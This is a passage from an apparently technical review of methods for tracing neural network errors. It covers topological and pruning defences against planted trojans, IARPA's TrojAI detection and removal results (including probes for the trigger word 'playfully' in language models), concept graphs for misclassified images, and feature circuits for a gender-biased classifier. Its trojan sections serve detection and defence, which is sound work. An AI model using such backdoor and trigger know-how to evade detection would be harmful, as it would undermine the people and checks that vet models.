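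| Threshold | New edges | Separate groups | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4 | no |
| 0.3 | A–B, C–D | 2 | no |
| 0.4 | B–C | 1 | no |
| 0.5 | A–D | 1 | yes |
| 0.7 | A–C, B–D | 1 | no |

At a threshold of 0.5, the edges form an empty ring. At 0.7 the diagonals appear, and the resulting triangles fill the ring. The loop is born at 0.5 and dies at 0.7, so its persistence is 0.2. Groups die when they merge with others, which happens here at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the average death threshold is about 0.33.

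The loop appears because A and D, in the first and last layers, are more strongly correlated than A is with C or B with D. If the correlation between A and D were 0.2, their edge would appear only at 0.8. By then triangles would already cover the space between the four neurons, and no loop would last.

Different sets of neurons can describe the same hole. If layer 2 had another neuron, E, with exactly the same activations as B, the ring through E would describe the hole as well as the ring through B does. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and use the ring that their algorithm returns. The calculation is also large. One of their graphs, with 1,496 neurons, has about 558 million nodes, edges and triangles.

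### Loops between shallow and deep layers

Zheng and colleagues trained 70 clean and 70 trojaned ResNet18 networks on handwritten digits, then ran the same mixture of clean and triggered images through all 140. In the trojaned networks, groups of neurons merged at lower thresholds on average, which means the neurons were more strongly correlated. The most persistent loop also lasted over a wider range of thresholds. Both differences were significant at the 1% level in t-tests.

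In the trojaned networks, the most persistent loop often included an edge between a shallow layer and a deep one, which was rare in the clean networks. Zheng and colleagues call this edge a short cut. They suggest that a shallow neuron detects the trigger and that a deep neuron close to the output depends on it.

That is plausible, but the edge shows only that the two neurons' activity is correlated, so the short cut may be no shorter than any other route through the network. Two neurons that are active on triggered images and quiet on others will be correlated even if the signal passes through every layer between them, spread thinly over many neurons.

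Using only triggered images, Zheng and colleagues took the 500 most persistent loops in each network and counted how many layers the longest edge of each loop crossed. The average was higher for trojaned networks (p = 0.017). But only about 10 of the 70 trojaned networks had markedly long short cuts, and the researchers don't explain how these differ from the rest. Since the triggers also worked in the other networks, a trojan can't require a long short cut.

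They also construct two tiny networks, one clean and one trojaned, and prove that their loops differ. The proof shows that a trojan can change the loops, but not that it usually does.

The clean networks never saw the mark during training, so the loops and extra correlations might come from learning to recognise it rather than from giving a wrong answer. A comparison with networks trained on the same marked images, but with correct labels, would help separate these explanations.

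### Telling trojaned networks from clean ones

In practice, someone who downloads a network has no triggered images. Zheng and colleagues therefore built a detector that needs only a few clean images. It alters them one pixel or small patch at a time to get enough inputs for the correlations. It then summarises each network's loops and groups in 12 numbers, which a small classifier, trained on networks known to be trojaned or clean, uses to label the network. The table gives the detector's AUC for separating trojaned networks from clean ones.

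| Training images | Network design | Number of networks | AUC of the topological detector | Best AUC among four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet5 | 140 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Handwritten digits | ResNet18 | 120 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 120 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121 | 120 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

One of the four other methods used summary figures taken directly from the correlations, so the topological calculation does seem to help. But each test set held only 24 to 28 networks, a fifth of the total, and results were weaker on a public competition dataset of traffic signs. There the detector reached an AUC of 0.87 on ResNet50 networks, against 0.62 for the best alternative, and 0.69 on DenseNet121 networks, against 0.63.

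These scores are evidence of prediction (level 2), specifically of whether a network as a whole has a hidden trigger. The detector can warn a user not to trust a network, but it does not identify the neurons that make the trigger work.

### An earlier graph for adversarial examples

Two years earlier, Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, had used persistent homology to study adversarial examples, another kind of deliberate error. These are images with small changes calculated to make a network misclassify them. The error comes from the input, and the training data may be good.

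They build a separate graph for each image, using the network's actual connections. The edge from neuron $u$ to neuron $v$ has the weight

$$\phi(u,v) = |w_{uv}h_u|$$

where $h_u$ is the activation of $u$ and $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the connection. If $u$ has an activation of 2 and the connection has a weight of −0.5, the edge weight is 1. Their algorithm adds edges from the strongest to the weakest and records how groups form and merge. They left out loops because it was less clear what loops would mean for classification.

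They then trained a simple classifier to recognise an image's class from these groups. The classifier was 80% to 89% accurate on ordinary images of digits and clothing. They also tested it on 2,000 adversarial examples per network, all of which the network itself misclassified, and it recovered the true class 70% to 83% of the time. Gebhart and colleagues conclude that adversarial changes disturb the structures that the original image activates, rather than activating those of the wrong class, and that this disturbance grows in later layers.

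The recovery rates support this less strongly than they appear to. The graph includes the edges that leave the input pixels, and an adversarial example has almost the same pixels as the original. A classifier that used the pixels alone might recover the true class about as often, but the results table doesn't include that comparison. Even if the true class can still be read from the graph as a whole, that doesn't show where the network goes wrong, for the same reason that a successful probe doesn't.

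### Removing a trigger by pruning

Zheng and colleagues mention removing the abnormal structures as a future possibility, but they did not silence the neurons on a loop and measure whether the trigger still worked. This experiment would be fairly simple with their 140 networks. A loop is made of correlations, so it can't be deleted directly, but one could silence the neurons at the ends of its long edges and compare the result with a matched control.

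Other researchers have removed triggers by pruning, or permanently silencing, neurons chosen without a graph. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) starts from the observation that some neurons are almost inactive on clean images but become active when the trigger appears. The method prunes neurons in the last convolutional layer, starting with those least active on clean images, and stops when accuracy on clean images has dropped by more than 4%. This disabled the triggers in the paper's experiments.

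Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, choose which neurons to prune by how sensitive they are. They multiply each neuron's weights and bias by factors slightly above or below 1, searching for the factors that most damage the network's answers on clean images. These changes cause wrong answers more easily in a trojaned network than in a clean one, and most of the trojaned network's wrong answers are the trigger's target class, even though no trigger is present. This suggests that the sensitive neurons are involved in the trojan.

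To select them, Wu and Wang give each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1, which scales its weights, and look for the masks $m$ that minimise

$$\alpha L(m) + (1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta|,|\xi| \leq \epsilon} L(m+\delta,\, 1+\xi)$$

Here $L$ is the network's loss on clean images, $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the changes to the weights and biases, and $\epsilon$ limits their size. The first term is low when the network answers correctly, and the second is low when it still answers correctly under the worst changes. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the second term counts four times as much as the first. The method then prunes neurons whose mask ends up below 0.2.

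The search needed only 500 clean images. Wu and Wang tested it against six kinds of attack on ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They measured attack success, the share of triggered images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. On average across the six attacks, attack success fell from 97.6% to 1.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 94.0% to 92.5%. In a small network for handwritten digits, pruning just two neurons in the second layer left attack success at 0.43% and accuracy at 99.04%.

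For one of the six attacks, the paper also reports how many of the 4,810 neurons were pruned at different settings. More search steps mean a more thorough search for damaging changes.

| Largest change allowed ($\epsilon$) | Search steps | Neurons pruned | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.19% | 93.62% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 1.06% | 92.95% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.46% | 93.44% |
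| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.34% | 94.28% |

Pruning 233 neurons nearly eliminated the trigger's effect, while pruning 296 neurons chosen at another setting left the trigger working on almost a third of images. This is evidence that the choice of neurons matters, not just their number, though the two sets were not matched by layer or activity.

In another comparison, Wu and Wang learned the masks without the damaging changes. Pruning more than 5% of neurons by these masks also stopped the trigger, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary images much more. In this test, the sensitive neurons differ from the others mainly in that removing them has little effect on that accuracy.

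Together, these results reach level 3 and go much of the way to level 4. They also come close to level 5, since the change is permanent and the tests used new images. However, a triggered image may get a different wrong answer after pruning, which neither measure would record.

### When ordinary neurons carry the trigger

Pruning works well only if the trigger depends on neurons that the network can spare. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports that it failed in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by pulses. The experiment pruned neurons from the next-to-last layer, starting with those least active on clean inputs, until clean accuracy had dropped by four points. Attack success did not change in three of the combinations of dataset and network. In the others it dropped by at most 28 points, and the largest drops varied so much between training runs that they could be due to chance.

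The paper's explanation is that the network learned the trigger with neurons it also uses for normal inputs, so there was no dormant group to remove. That would fit the result, but the test covered only one layer and one way of ranking neurons. The trigger might also depend on neurons elsewhere.

If the explanation is right, localisation could still find neurons that carry the error, but silencing them would also damage correct answers, as silencing unit C did in the invented cat example.

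### Detection and removal in the TrojAI programme

The largest body of evidence on planted triggers comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a network's weights. It is fast, but much less effective on large networks than on small ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that produces the planted behaviour. It takes far more computation, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. Neither approach requires knowing which neurons carry the trigger.

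The report calls removal without harm to normal performance an unsolved scientific problem. Even when a method weakens a trojan, defenders can't be certain that nothing remains. To score attempts at removal, the programme combined the two things that matter:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{before}}}$$

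ASR is attack success and ACC is clean accuracy. For a clean network, the first factor is set to 1. One comparison on image classifiers gave these results:

| Method | Attack success afterwards | Clean accuracy, trojaned networks | Clean accuracy, clean networks | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
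| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Pruning did worst, and it did the most harm to networks without a trojan. The test used a simple form of pruning, so the results do not contradict Wu and Wang's. The best method used a second network that adjusts an input's activations using 300 clean reference images. This second network was trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned, and on examples of triggered images, which a defender may not have. The method can suppress an error without identifying the neurons that caused it.

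### Looking for the trigger inside language models

Some of the TrojAI researchers tried to find the trojan's internal representation. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of two question-answering language models, one clean and one trojaned with the trigger word "playfully". A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in this case 16,384. If a feature represented the trojan, the trigger should change the active features more in the trojaned model than in the clean one.

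A difference did appear at several layers. But the researchers had included a control word, "talkative", that triggered nothing, and the same kind of difference appeared in comparisons without the real trigger. They therefore could not conclude that the autoencoders had found a trojan feature.

Linear probes gave clearer results. Reese and colleagues trained probes on 40 language models to distinguish inputs that set off the trojan from inputs that did not. The best probe for each trojan had an average AUC of 0.935. In one version of the test, the harmless inputs contained only the last word of the trigger. Probes on the models' input then did no better than chance, but performance improved until about the fourth layer, where most probes levelled off. Reese and colleagues suggest that most of the trojan behaviour appears around that layer.

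The probes may instead have learned to recognise the trigger phrase. A model would also need a few layers to combine several words into a representation of a phrase, whether or not the phrase affected its output. Running the same probes on a clean model would help to distinguish these two explanations, but intervening on the probe's direction at layer 4 would be a better test.

### How far planted errors resemble natural ones

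Most planted triggers work almost every time, whereas the network in the earlier example only sometimes misread cats on grass. To test how much this difference matters, the TrojAI researchers ran existing detectors on language models with less reliable triggers. For question-answering models, the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. In a later round with large language models, four detectors that had scored a perfect 1.0 on reliable triggers varied widely on 12 models with weaker triggers, and the worst did roughly as well as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but they are enough to show that a perfect score on reliable triggers does not guarantee success on weaker ones.

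The report also describes "natural trojans", which networks learn from ordinary data without an attacker, such as a link between cows and grassy backgrounds. An attacker might exploit these much like a planted trigger. They are closer to the errors most developers face, but they lack the main advantage of planted triggers as a test, because nobody knows in advance what the natural triggers are or how many there are.

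## Graphs of visual concepts and the layer where a mistake begins

Explaining a natural error requires working out what in the image misled the network. A list of suspicious units helps little unless a person can tell what the units respond to. Several research groups have therefore built graphs whose nodes stand for things a person can recognise, such as a wheel, a hand or a patch of grass, and some have traced individual mistakes back through these graphs. The resulting explanations are easy to understand but may still be wrong.

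### Hands and fish in Summit

*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) built a graph for each of the 1,000 classes that the convolutional network InceptionV1 recognises. For every image, Hohman and colleagues noted the most active units in each layer. They estimated how much each unit contributed to each unit in the next layer by applying the relevant part of the later unit's filter to the earlier unit's output and taking the highest value. Over all images of a class, they counted how often each unit was among the most active and how often each connection was among the strongest. They then used a version of PageRank that favours the most active units to choose a small part of this graph to display. They call the result an attribution graph, although it describes a whole class instead of one input.

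In the graph for "tench", a yellow-brown fish, the early layers had no fish units but many that responded to fingers, hands and people. Units for scales and fish bodies appeared only in a middle layer, and none responded to a fish's eye, face or fins. Most of the tench photographs showed a person holding the fish. For comparison, Hohman and colleagues checked the graph for lionfish, which people seldom hold because its spines are venomous, and found no units for people. Anglers' habit of holding their catch in photographs also explained why a probe labelled flatfish as men.

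InceptionV1 classifies tench accurately, so this graph is about correct answers, but it suggests that the network might miss a tench in a river or report one when somebody holds up a different fish. Hohman and colleagues did not count such errors, and they did not silence the hand units to see whether the tench score fell, so the evidence stays at level 1.

The researchers' own results show why such a test matters. Five units ranked as important for many classes even though they responded to irrelevant things, such as the frame of the image. The researchers manually excluded these units and rebuilt all the graphs. They could recognise the problem because a frame is obviously irrelevant to a fish. A hand holding the fish is a more plausible clue, but the ranking alone can't show that the network relies on it.

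### Building a concept connectome

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, use concepts rather than units as nodes because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Each concept is a feature defined by a group of image regions with similar activations in one layer.

The method takes 50 images of a class and a few chosen layers, usually four. It divides each image into regions with similar activations in the last of these layers, then divides each region further using the layer before, and so on down to the earliest. A photograph of a tow truck might split into truck and background, and the truck into cab and wheels.

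Next, the method runs each region through the network separately, with everything outside the region set to zero. For each layer, it groups the regions from all 50 images into 25 clusters by their activations and drops clusters that are too small. The remaining clusters are the concepts, and a person can name each one by looking at its regions.

An edge estimates how much an earlier concept, such as "wheel", contributes to a later one, such as "wheel on the road". The method trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of wheel regions from those of random images, which gives a direction $v$ that points towards "wheel". For every region $x$ in the later concept, it then computes

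$$S(x) = -\nabla_{z}\lVert f(z) - q\rVert \cdot v$$

where $z$ is the region's activation in the earlier layer, $f$ stands for the layers in between and $q$ is the centre of the later concept. $S(x)$ is positive if a small step towards "wheel" brings the region closer to that centre. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but its explanation requires one.) The edge weight is the share of regions for which $S(x)$ is positive. If the step helps 34 of 40 regions, the weight is 0.85. The weight ignores the size of the effect, so a tiny push on all 40 regions would give the maximum weight of 1.

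Kowal and colleagues checked each part of the method. In ResNet50, the average region grew from 4.2% of the image in the first chosen layer to 47.9% in the last, which is consistent with later units responding to larger parts of the image. This growth was nearly guaranteed, though, because the regions in an earlier layer are always pieces of those in a later one. They also found that concepts with stronger paths to a class tended to produce higher scores for that class when the network was given only those concepts' regions.

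Their test of the concepts themselves was an intervention. For 50 classes, they picked one concept at random in each of four layers and subtracted its direction from the activations:

$$z' = z - \epsilon\,\frac{q}{\lVert q\rVert}$$

As $\epsilon$ grew, subtracting a concept reduced accuracy faster than subtracting a random direction. This is level 3 evidence that the concepts matter for recognising a class. However, a random direction is a weak control because activations in networks like ResNet50 are mostly zero or positive. Subtracting the centre of almost any cluster therefore weakens many active units at once, whereas subtracting a random direction strengthens about as many as it weakens. Subtracting a concept that belongs to a different class would have been a harder test.

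### A tricycle that ResNet50 called a rickshaw

The main debugging example is a photograph of a tricycle with a collapsible hood, which ResNet50 classified as a rickshaw. Kowal and colleagues built one graph for "rickshaw" and another for "tricycle". They divided the photograph into regions and checked, layer by layer, which graph contained the concept closest to each region.

Most of the regions were closer to rickshaw concepts. The wheel and handlebar matched tricycle concepts, but the hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts from layer 2 to layer 4. The photograph also lacked some things in the tricycle graph, such as children. In the text, Kowal and colleagues say that the rickshaw concepts "may cause the error". In the caption, they state more firmly that the model wrongly focused on the hood, starting at layer 2.

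They describe one other case, in which the same network classified a church as a vault. The door matched a church concept, while the cement frame around it matched vault concepts, again from layer 2 onwards. The sky and columns typical of other churches were missing.

They report no test of either diagnosis, although they already had a tool that could subtract the hood concept at layer 2 to check whether the answer changed from "rickshaw" to "tricycle". Subtracting other rickshaw concepts by the same amount would have provided a control, and subtracting the hood concept when the network was shown real rickshaws would have revealed whether this spoiled correct answers. At least three explanations could account for the tricycle error. The hood or the background may have misled the network, or the network may have needed a child in the photograph to recognize a tricycle. Painting out the hood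 in one copy of the photograph and adding a child to another would help to distinguish these explanations.

There is also no baseline from correctly classified tricycle photographs. The wheels and roads in them presumably look much like those in rickshaw photographs, so some of their regions probably match rickshaw concepts too. Without knowing how many do, we can't tell whether this photograph was unusual. Establishing a systematic error would also take a whole set of photographs of hooded tricycles, not just one.

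### Ropes in a picture of a pineapple

Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2021), in *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, trace errors through a graph of "visual words". Each position in a convolutional layer has a list of activations, one per filter. The method clusters these lists with a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, and each cluster is a word. For VGG-16, they modelled four layers, with dictionaries of 100, 200, 450 and 1,500 words. Training on every ImageNet class at once would have needed too much memory, so each model covers one class and the classes the network confuses with it.

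They chose the words partly for how well a simple classifier could predict an image's class from their counts, so it is unsurprising that many of them look typical of a class.

To explain a word $s$ in one layer, the algorithm scores each word $t$ in the part of the layer below that feeds into it:

$$\mathrm{score}(t) = Q_t \,\log\frac{P(t \mid s)}{P(t)}$$

$Q_t$ is the number of times $t$ appears there, $P(t \mid s)$ is how common $t$ usually is beneath $s$, and $P(t)$ is how common it is in general. A word that appears 12 times and makes up 30% of the words beneath $s$ but 10% overall scores $12\ln 3 \approx 13.2$. A word that appears 30 times but makes up 22% of the words beneath $s$ and 20% overall scores only about 2.9. The algorithm starts from the network's answer, keeps the few highest-scoring words in the layer below, and repeats this down to the lowest layer.

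VGG-16 classified a picture of a pineapple as a swing. The highest modelled layer of its graph contained visual words that Konforti and colleagues named "vertical rope shape", "sand texture" and "grass/foliage texture". The rope shape led down to vertical stripes, then to an isolated vertical line, and finally to green and bright vertical edges. ResNet50 classified the same picture correctly, and its graph contained visual words that covered the pineapple.

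The arrows show only association, because the scores come from how often words occur together and not from the network's weights. Vertical lines over sand and grass could plausibly suggest a playground swing, but Konforti and colleagues did not test this by removing the lines from the picture or changing the activations behind the rope word. The algorithm starts from "swing" and looks for words that go with it, so it will return its best candidates for any answer. ResNet50's success shows that the picture contains enough information to recognise a pineapple, but not which part of VGG-16 failed.

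### At which layer did the mistake begin?

Both methods identify the layer where a mistake begins, as does a simpler example from Konforti and colleagues, in which a network without convolutions classified a car as a truck. They assigned the network's whole activity in each layer to one of 40 clusters and found the most likely sequence of clusters for this image. At the third layer, the sequence could continue towards either cars or trucks. The rear of the car resembled the front of a truck, and the image was assigned to a truck cluster and stayed in truck clusters until the output.

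A change of cluster is a poor guide to where an error begins, because it can happen when two distances are almost equal. These invented distances for the tricycle's hood show the problem:

| Layer | Nearest tricycle concept | Nearest rickshaw concept | Closer match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.1 | Tricycle |
| 2 | 5.1 | 5.0 | Rickshaw |
| 3 | 5.2 | 4.9 | Rickshaw |
| 4 | 8.0 | 4.0 | Rickshaw |

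The match changes at layer 2, but the two distances there differ by only 2%. A clear gap appears at layer 4, which may be where most of the error arises. Reporting the distances would show how decisive the change at layer 2 was.

The connectome method divides the image into regions from the last layer downwards, so the outline of the hood at layer 2 depends on how layer 4 grouped the image. The graph may show a separate hood at layer 2 only because a later layer separated it. The four "layers" of ResNet50 are the same large blocks that GRAPHIC probed. Kowal and colleagues can analyse any layer they select, but a graph of every layer takes 36 hours to build on average, compared with 15 minutes for four.

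Activation patching can replace a whole layer's output with the output from a correctly classified car. In a network like the one that misread the car, this changes the answer to "car" at any layer, because the later layers receive no other input. A more informative test would shift the activations only along the difference between the car and truck clusters, and compare the effect with that of an equally large shift in another direction.

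### Choosing the example and naming the concepts

The connectome paper presents two of the thousands of mistakes ResNet50 makes on ImageNet, and we don't know how many of the others would be as easy to explain. A hooded tricycle misclassified as a rickshaw makes a good illustration because a person can guess the reason before seeing the graph. It would be more informative to sample a hundred errors at random and report how often the graph identifies a specific concept and how often removing that concept corrects the answer.

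Naming the clusters can also make an explanation look stronger than it is. Konforti and colleagues say they added the labels for convenience. Someone who knows that the network answered "swing" is more likely to call a vertical line a rope, when they might otherwise have called it a stalk or a fence post. One precaution would be to have people name the clusters without telling them the network's answer.

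Automatic naming can give a neuron the wrong label. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) describe a neuron that was first labelled "pool table" but responded more strongly to images of weightlifting. Their method uses a language model to suggest labels and an image generator to produce pictures of each one, then measures how strongly the neuron responds. On average, about a quarter of the concepts it found were missing from the predefined vocabularies. They also edited labelled concepts out of images and measured how much the neuron's activation dropped. This tests whether the label fits the neuron, but not whether the neuron causes a wrong answer.

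A name that accurately describes what activates a unit can still leave out what suppresses it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, show that many units respond to the *absence* of something. They took the 100 images that activated each unit most and pasted a small patch into a corner. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch from the images that activated the unit least. In one case, features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog, suppressed a unit important for recognising Border collies.

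The graphs above mostly leave out this kind of influence. Summit keeps the largest positive contributions, and the inference graph keeps words that are unusually common beneath the word it explains. In a connectome, an edge weight near 0 means that one concept consistently pushes regions away from another, but the drawing shows it as a faint line, so it looks unimportant. If ResNet50 recognises a tricycle partly by the absence of a hood, none of these graphs would make that easy to see.

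This matters for repairs. Hesse and colleagues trained a network to classify skin lesions on images in which every benign lesion came with a coloured patch and no malignant one did. They then tried training penalties that discourage the network from using the patch:

| Penalty during training | Accuracy, no patches | Accuracy, patches only on malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 2% |
| Using the patch as a sign of "benign" | 77% | 41% |
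| Also using its absence as a sign of "malignant" | 81% | 59% |

A network trained on data without the bias also reached 81% on images without patches, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias. The last column suggests that some bias remains, because the network trained with both penalties recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one.

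### Interventions on visual circuits in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of vision models intervene more often, usually on a circuit, a small part of the network that researchers think carries out a particular task. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) find circuits for one image at a time. They start with units whose activation on that image is in the top 1% across the dataset. They silence each unit in turn, see which units in the next layer become less active, and connect the silenced unit to those that also tend to respond to the same images.

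They then set all the units in an image's circuits to zero and measured the average class score over 100 images. For comparison, they silenced the same number of units outside the circuits, or the same number chosen at random:

| Network | Nothing silenced | Circuits | Outside the circuits | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 16.12 | 15.66 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 14.58 | 13.80 |
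| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.93 | 19.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.88 | 15.01 |

The circuits clearly matter more than the other units. But each circuit starts from unusually active units, and the comparison sets, like those for the neuron clusters described earlier, aren't matched for activity. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also warns that setting components to zero can push a model far outside its normal range and cause effects unrelated to what those components do.

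*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a similar comparison. At four noise levels, adding noise to the features in a circuit changed the prediction much more than adding the same noise to an equal number of features outside it. The method had selected the circuit's features for their high contribution, so this control is also fairly easy to beat.

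*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more targeted change in a model that takes both images and text. After experts grouped the model's features by hand, the researchers suppressed the features for Mars and activated those for Earth, and the output changed to Earth-related concepts. This shows that the features influence the model's output, but the experiment did not correct a mistake.

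Kwon and colleagues applied their method to an image of a schipperke, a small black dog, that ResNet50 had misclassified as a soccer ball. They either silenced each circuit from the network's last block or doubled its activations, then measured the score for "schipperke". The score rose when they silenced a circuit that responds to soccer balls and when they strengthened one that responds to features of the dog.

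This goes further than the tricycle and pineapple examples, because the researchers changed the suspected part and measured an effect on the correct class. But they report only the score for "schipperke", not whether the network changed its answer. If the soccer ball score rose by as much, the mistake would remain. They also highlight the circuits with the largest effects, but some circuit would rank first even if all the differences were due to chance. A comparison with random sets of units would have helped, as would a test on other black dogs.

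They also asked 33 people to judge the circuits, and 70% agreed that these showed more meaningful and diverse concepts than a connectome. This result is useful because people have to read the graphs, but a graph they find meaningful may still give the wrong reason for an error.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, come closest to correcting errors. They study vision transformers, in which each component adds its output to a running total that later components read. An edge carries one component's output $r_u$ to a later component $v$. To find the edges that matter for recognising a zebra, they run the network on a photograph $x$ of a zebra and on a copy $\tilde{x}$ in which software has replaced the zebra with plausible background. The later component then receives

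$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_u \left(i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde{x})\right)$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for all others. The method tries removing one edge at a time and leaves it out if the score for "zebra" hardly changes relative to other classes. This is activation patching, so the edges come from interventions instead of from correlations or clusters. Using background in place of zeros also keeps the activations closer to normal.

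Żukowska and colleagues correct a mistake by finding the circuit behind the wrong answer and weakening the direction in its activations that separates corrupted from clean images. They report that this corrects confusions between similar classes and protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text, against misleading words added to a picture. Both settings involve attacks, so the errors are more like those caused by a planted trigger than like the error with the hooded tricycle. For a natural error, the method would need pairs of images that differ only in the suspected cause, such as a tricycle with its hood and the same tricycle with the hood painted out.

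## Removing the features behind a biased text classifier

A network's errors are easier to diagnose when the misleading cue is known in advance. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) set up such a case for text. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could succeed by using gender alone. They then identified the internal features that encoded gender, removed them, and tested the classifier on biographies that included female professors and male nurses.

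As with a planted trigger, the researchers knew where the error came from. But here the misleading clue was ordinary language, such as the word "she", so the test is closer to an error a developer might run into by accident.

### Why the nodes are features

Marks and colleagues built their classifiers on two language models, the very small Pythia-70M and Google's larger Gemma-2-2B. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a list of activations for each token at every layer.

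The neurons in these lists are hard to interpret. People rated how clear the meaning of each neuron or feature was on a scale from 0 to 100. The neurons with the most influence on the Pythia classifier scored 36.0 on average, while the most influential features scored 81.5. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and a broader group might well have disagreed more.

The features come from sparse autoencoders, the tool with which the TrojAI researchers failed to isolate a trigger. An autoencoder rewrites a list of activations $x$ as

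$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a feature, a fixed direction of length 1, and $f_i(x)$ is its activation, which is never negative. $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the features fail to capture. For Pythia, Marks and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each part of each layer, with 64 times as many features as there are numbers in $x$. Training minimises

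$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction without $\epsilon(x)$. The first term is small when the reconstruction is accurate. The second adds up the feature activations and multiplies the sum by $\lambda$, here 0.1, so it rewards descriptions that use only a few features.

Suppose the word "she" sets one neuron to 3 and another to 4. Two features, one for each neuron, could describe this exactly, with a penalty of $0.1 \times (3 + 4) = 0.7$. A single feature pointing in the combined direction would also describe it exactly. Its activation would be $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so the penalty would be only $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. If the combination is common, training will tend to produce a feature for it.

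Graphs of features were also smaller than graphs of neurons in a separate test, where the models had to choose verb forms such as "is" or "are". In the feature graphs, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. The comparison is not quite fair, because the feature graphs also contain the leftover terms $\epsilon(x)$, each of which combines many numbers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that neurons do not need such large graphs.

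### How much does one feature matter?

The direct way to measure a feature's influence is to change its activation and run the model again. The result is its indirect effect,

$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid a = a_{\mathrm{patch}}) - m(x)$$

where $m$ is a measure of the output, $a$ is the feature's activation and $a_{\mathrm{patch}}$ is the new value. In activation patching, the new value comes from another input. A biography has no natural partner, so Marks and colleagues used zero. Their measure $m$ can be the classifier's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the correct profession.

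Running the model once for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the effect. The simplest estimate is attribution patching, described earlier, which multiplies the slope of $m$ at the original activation by the change in activation. For example, suppose a classifier gives "nurse" the probability $1/(1 + e^{-(a-1)})$, where $a$ is the activation of a feature for "she". On one nurse's biography $a$ is 4, so the probability is 0.95 and the loss $m$ is 0.05. The slope of the loss there is about −0.047. Setting the feature to zero changes its activation by −4, so the estimated effect is $-0.047 \times -4 \approx 0.19$.

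The true effect is much larger than the estimate. Setting the feature to zero lowers the probability of "nurse" to 0.27 and raises the loss by 1.26, to 1.31. The estimate is too low because the classifier was already nearly certain, so a small change in the feature barely changes the loss.

A better estimate averages the slope at ten points between the old and new values, which gives 1.40 in this example. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was accurate for most nodes but too low in the earliest layers, so they used the ten-point version.

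To build the graph, they added up each feature's effects over all the tokens in a biography, averaged over biographies, and kept the features whose average effect exceeded a threshold. An edge from feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ has the estimated weight

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \; \nabla_u d \; (u_{\mathrm{patch}} - u_{\mathrm{clean}})$$

where $u_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the original activation of $u$ and $u_{\mathrm{patch}}$ is the new one. This is the effect that $u$ has on the output by changing $d$, with everything between the two held constant. The finished graph is what they call a sparse feature circuit.

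### Professors and nurses

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, which *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes as a collection of about 400,000 short texts, each labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. Marks and colleagues took two sets from it. The "ambiguous" set contains only male professors and female nurses. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

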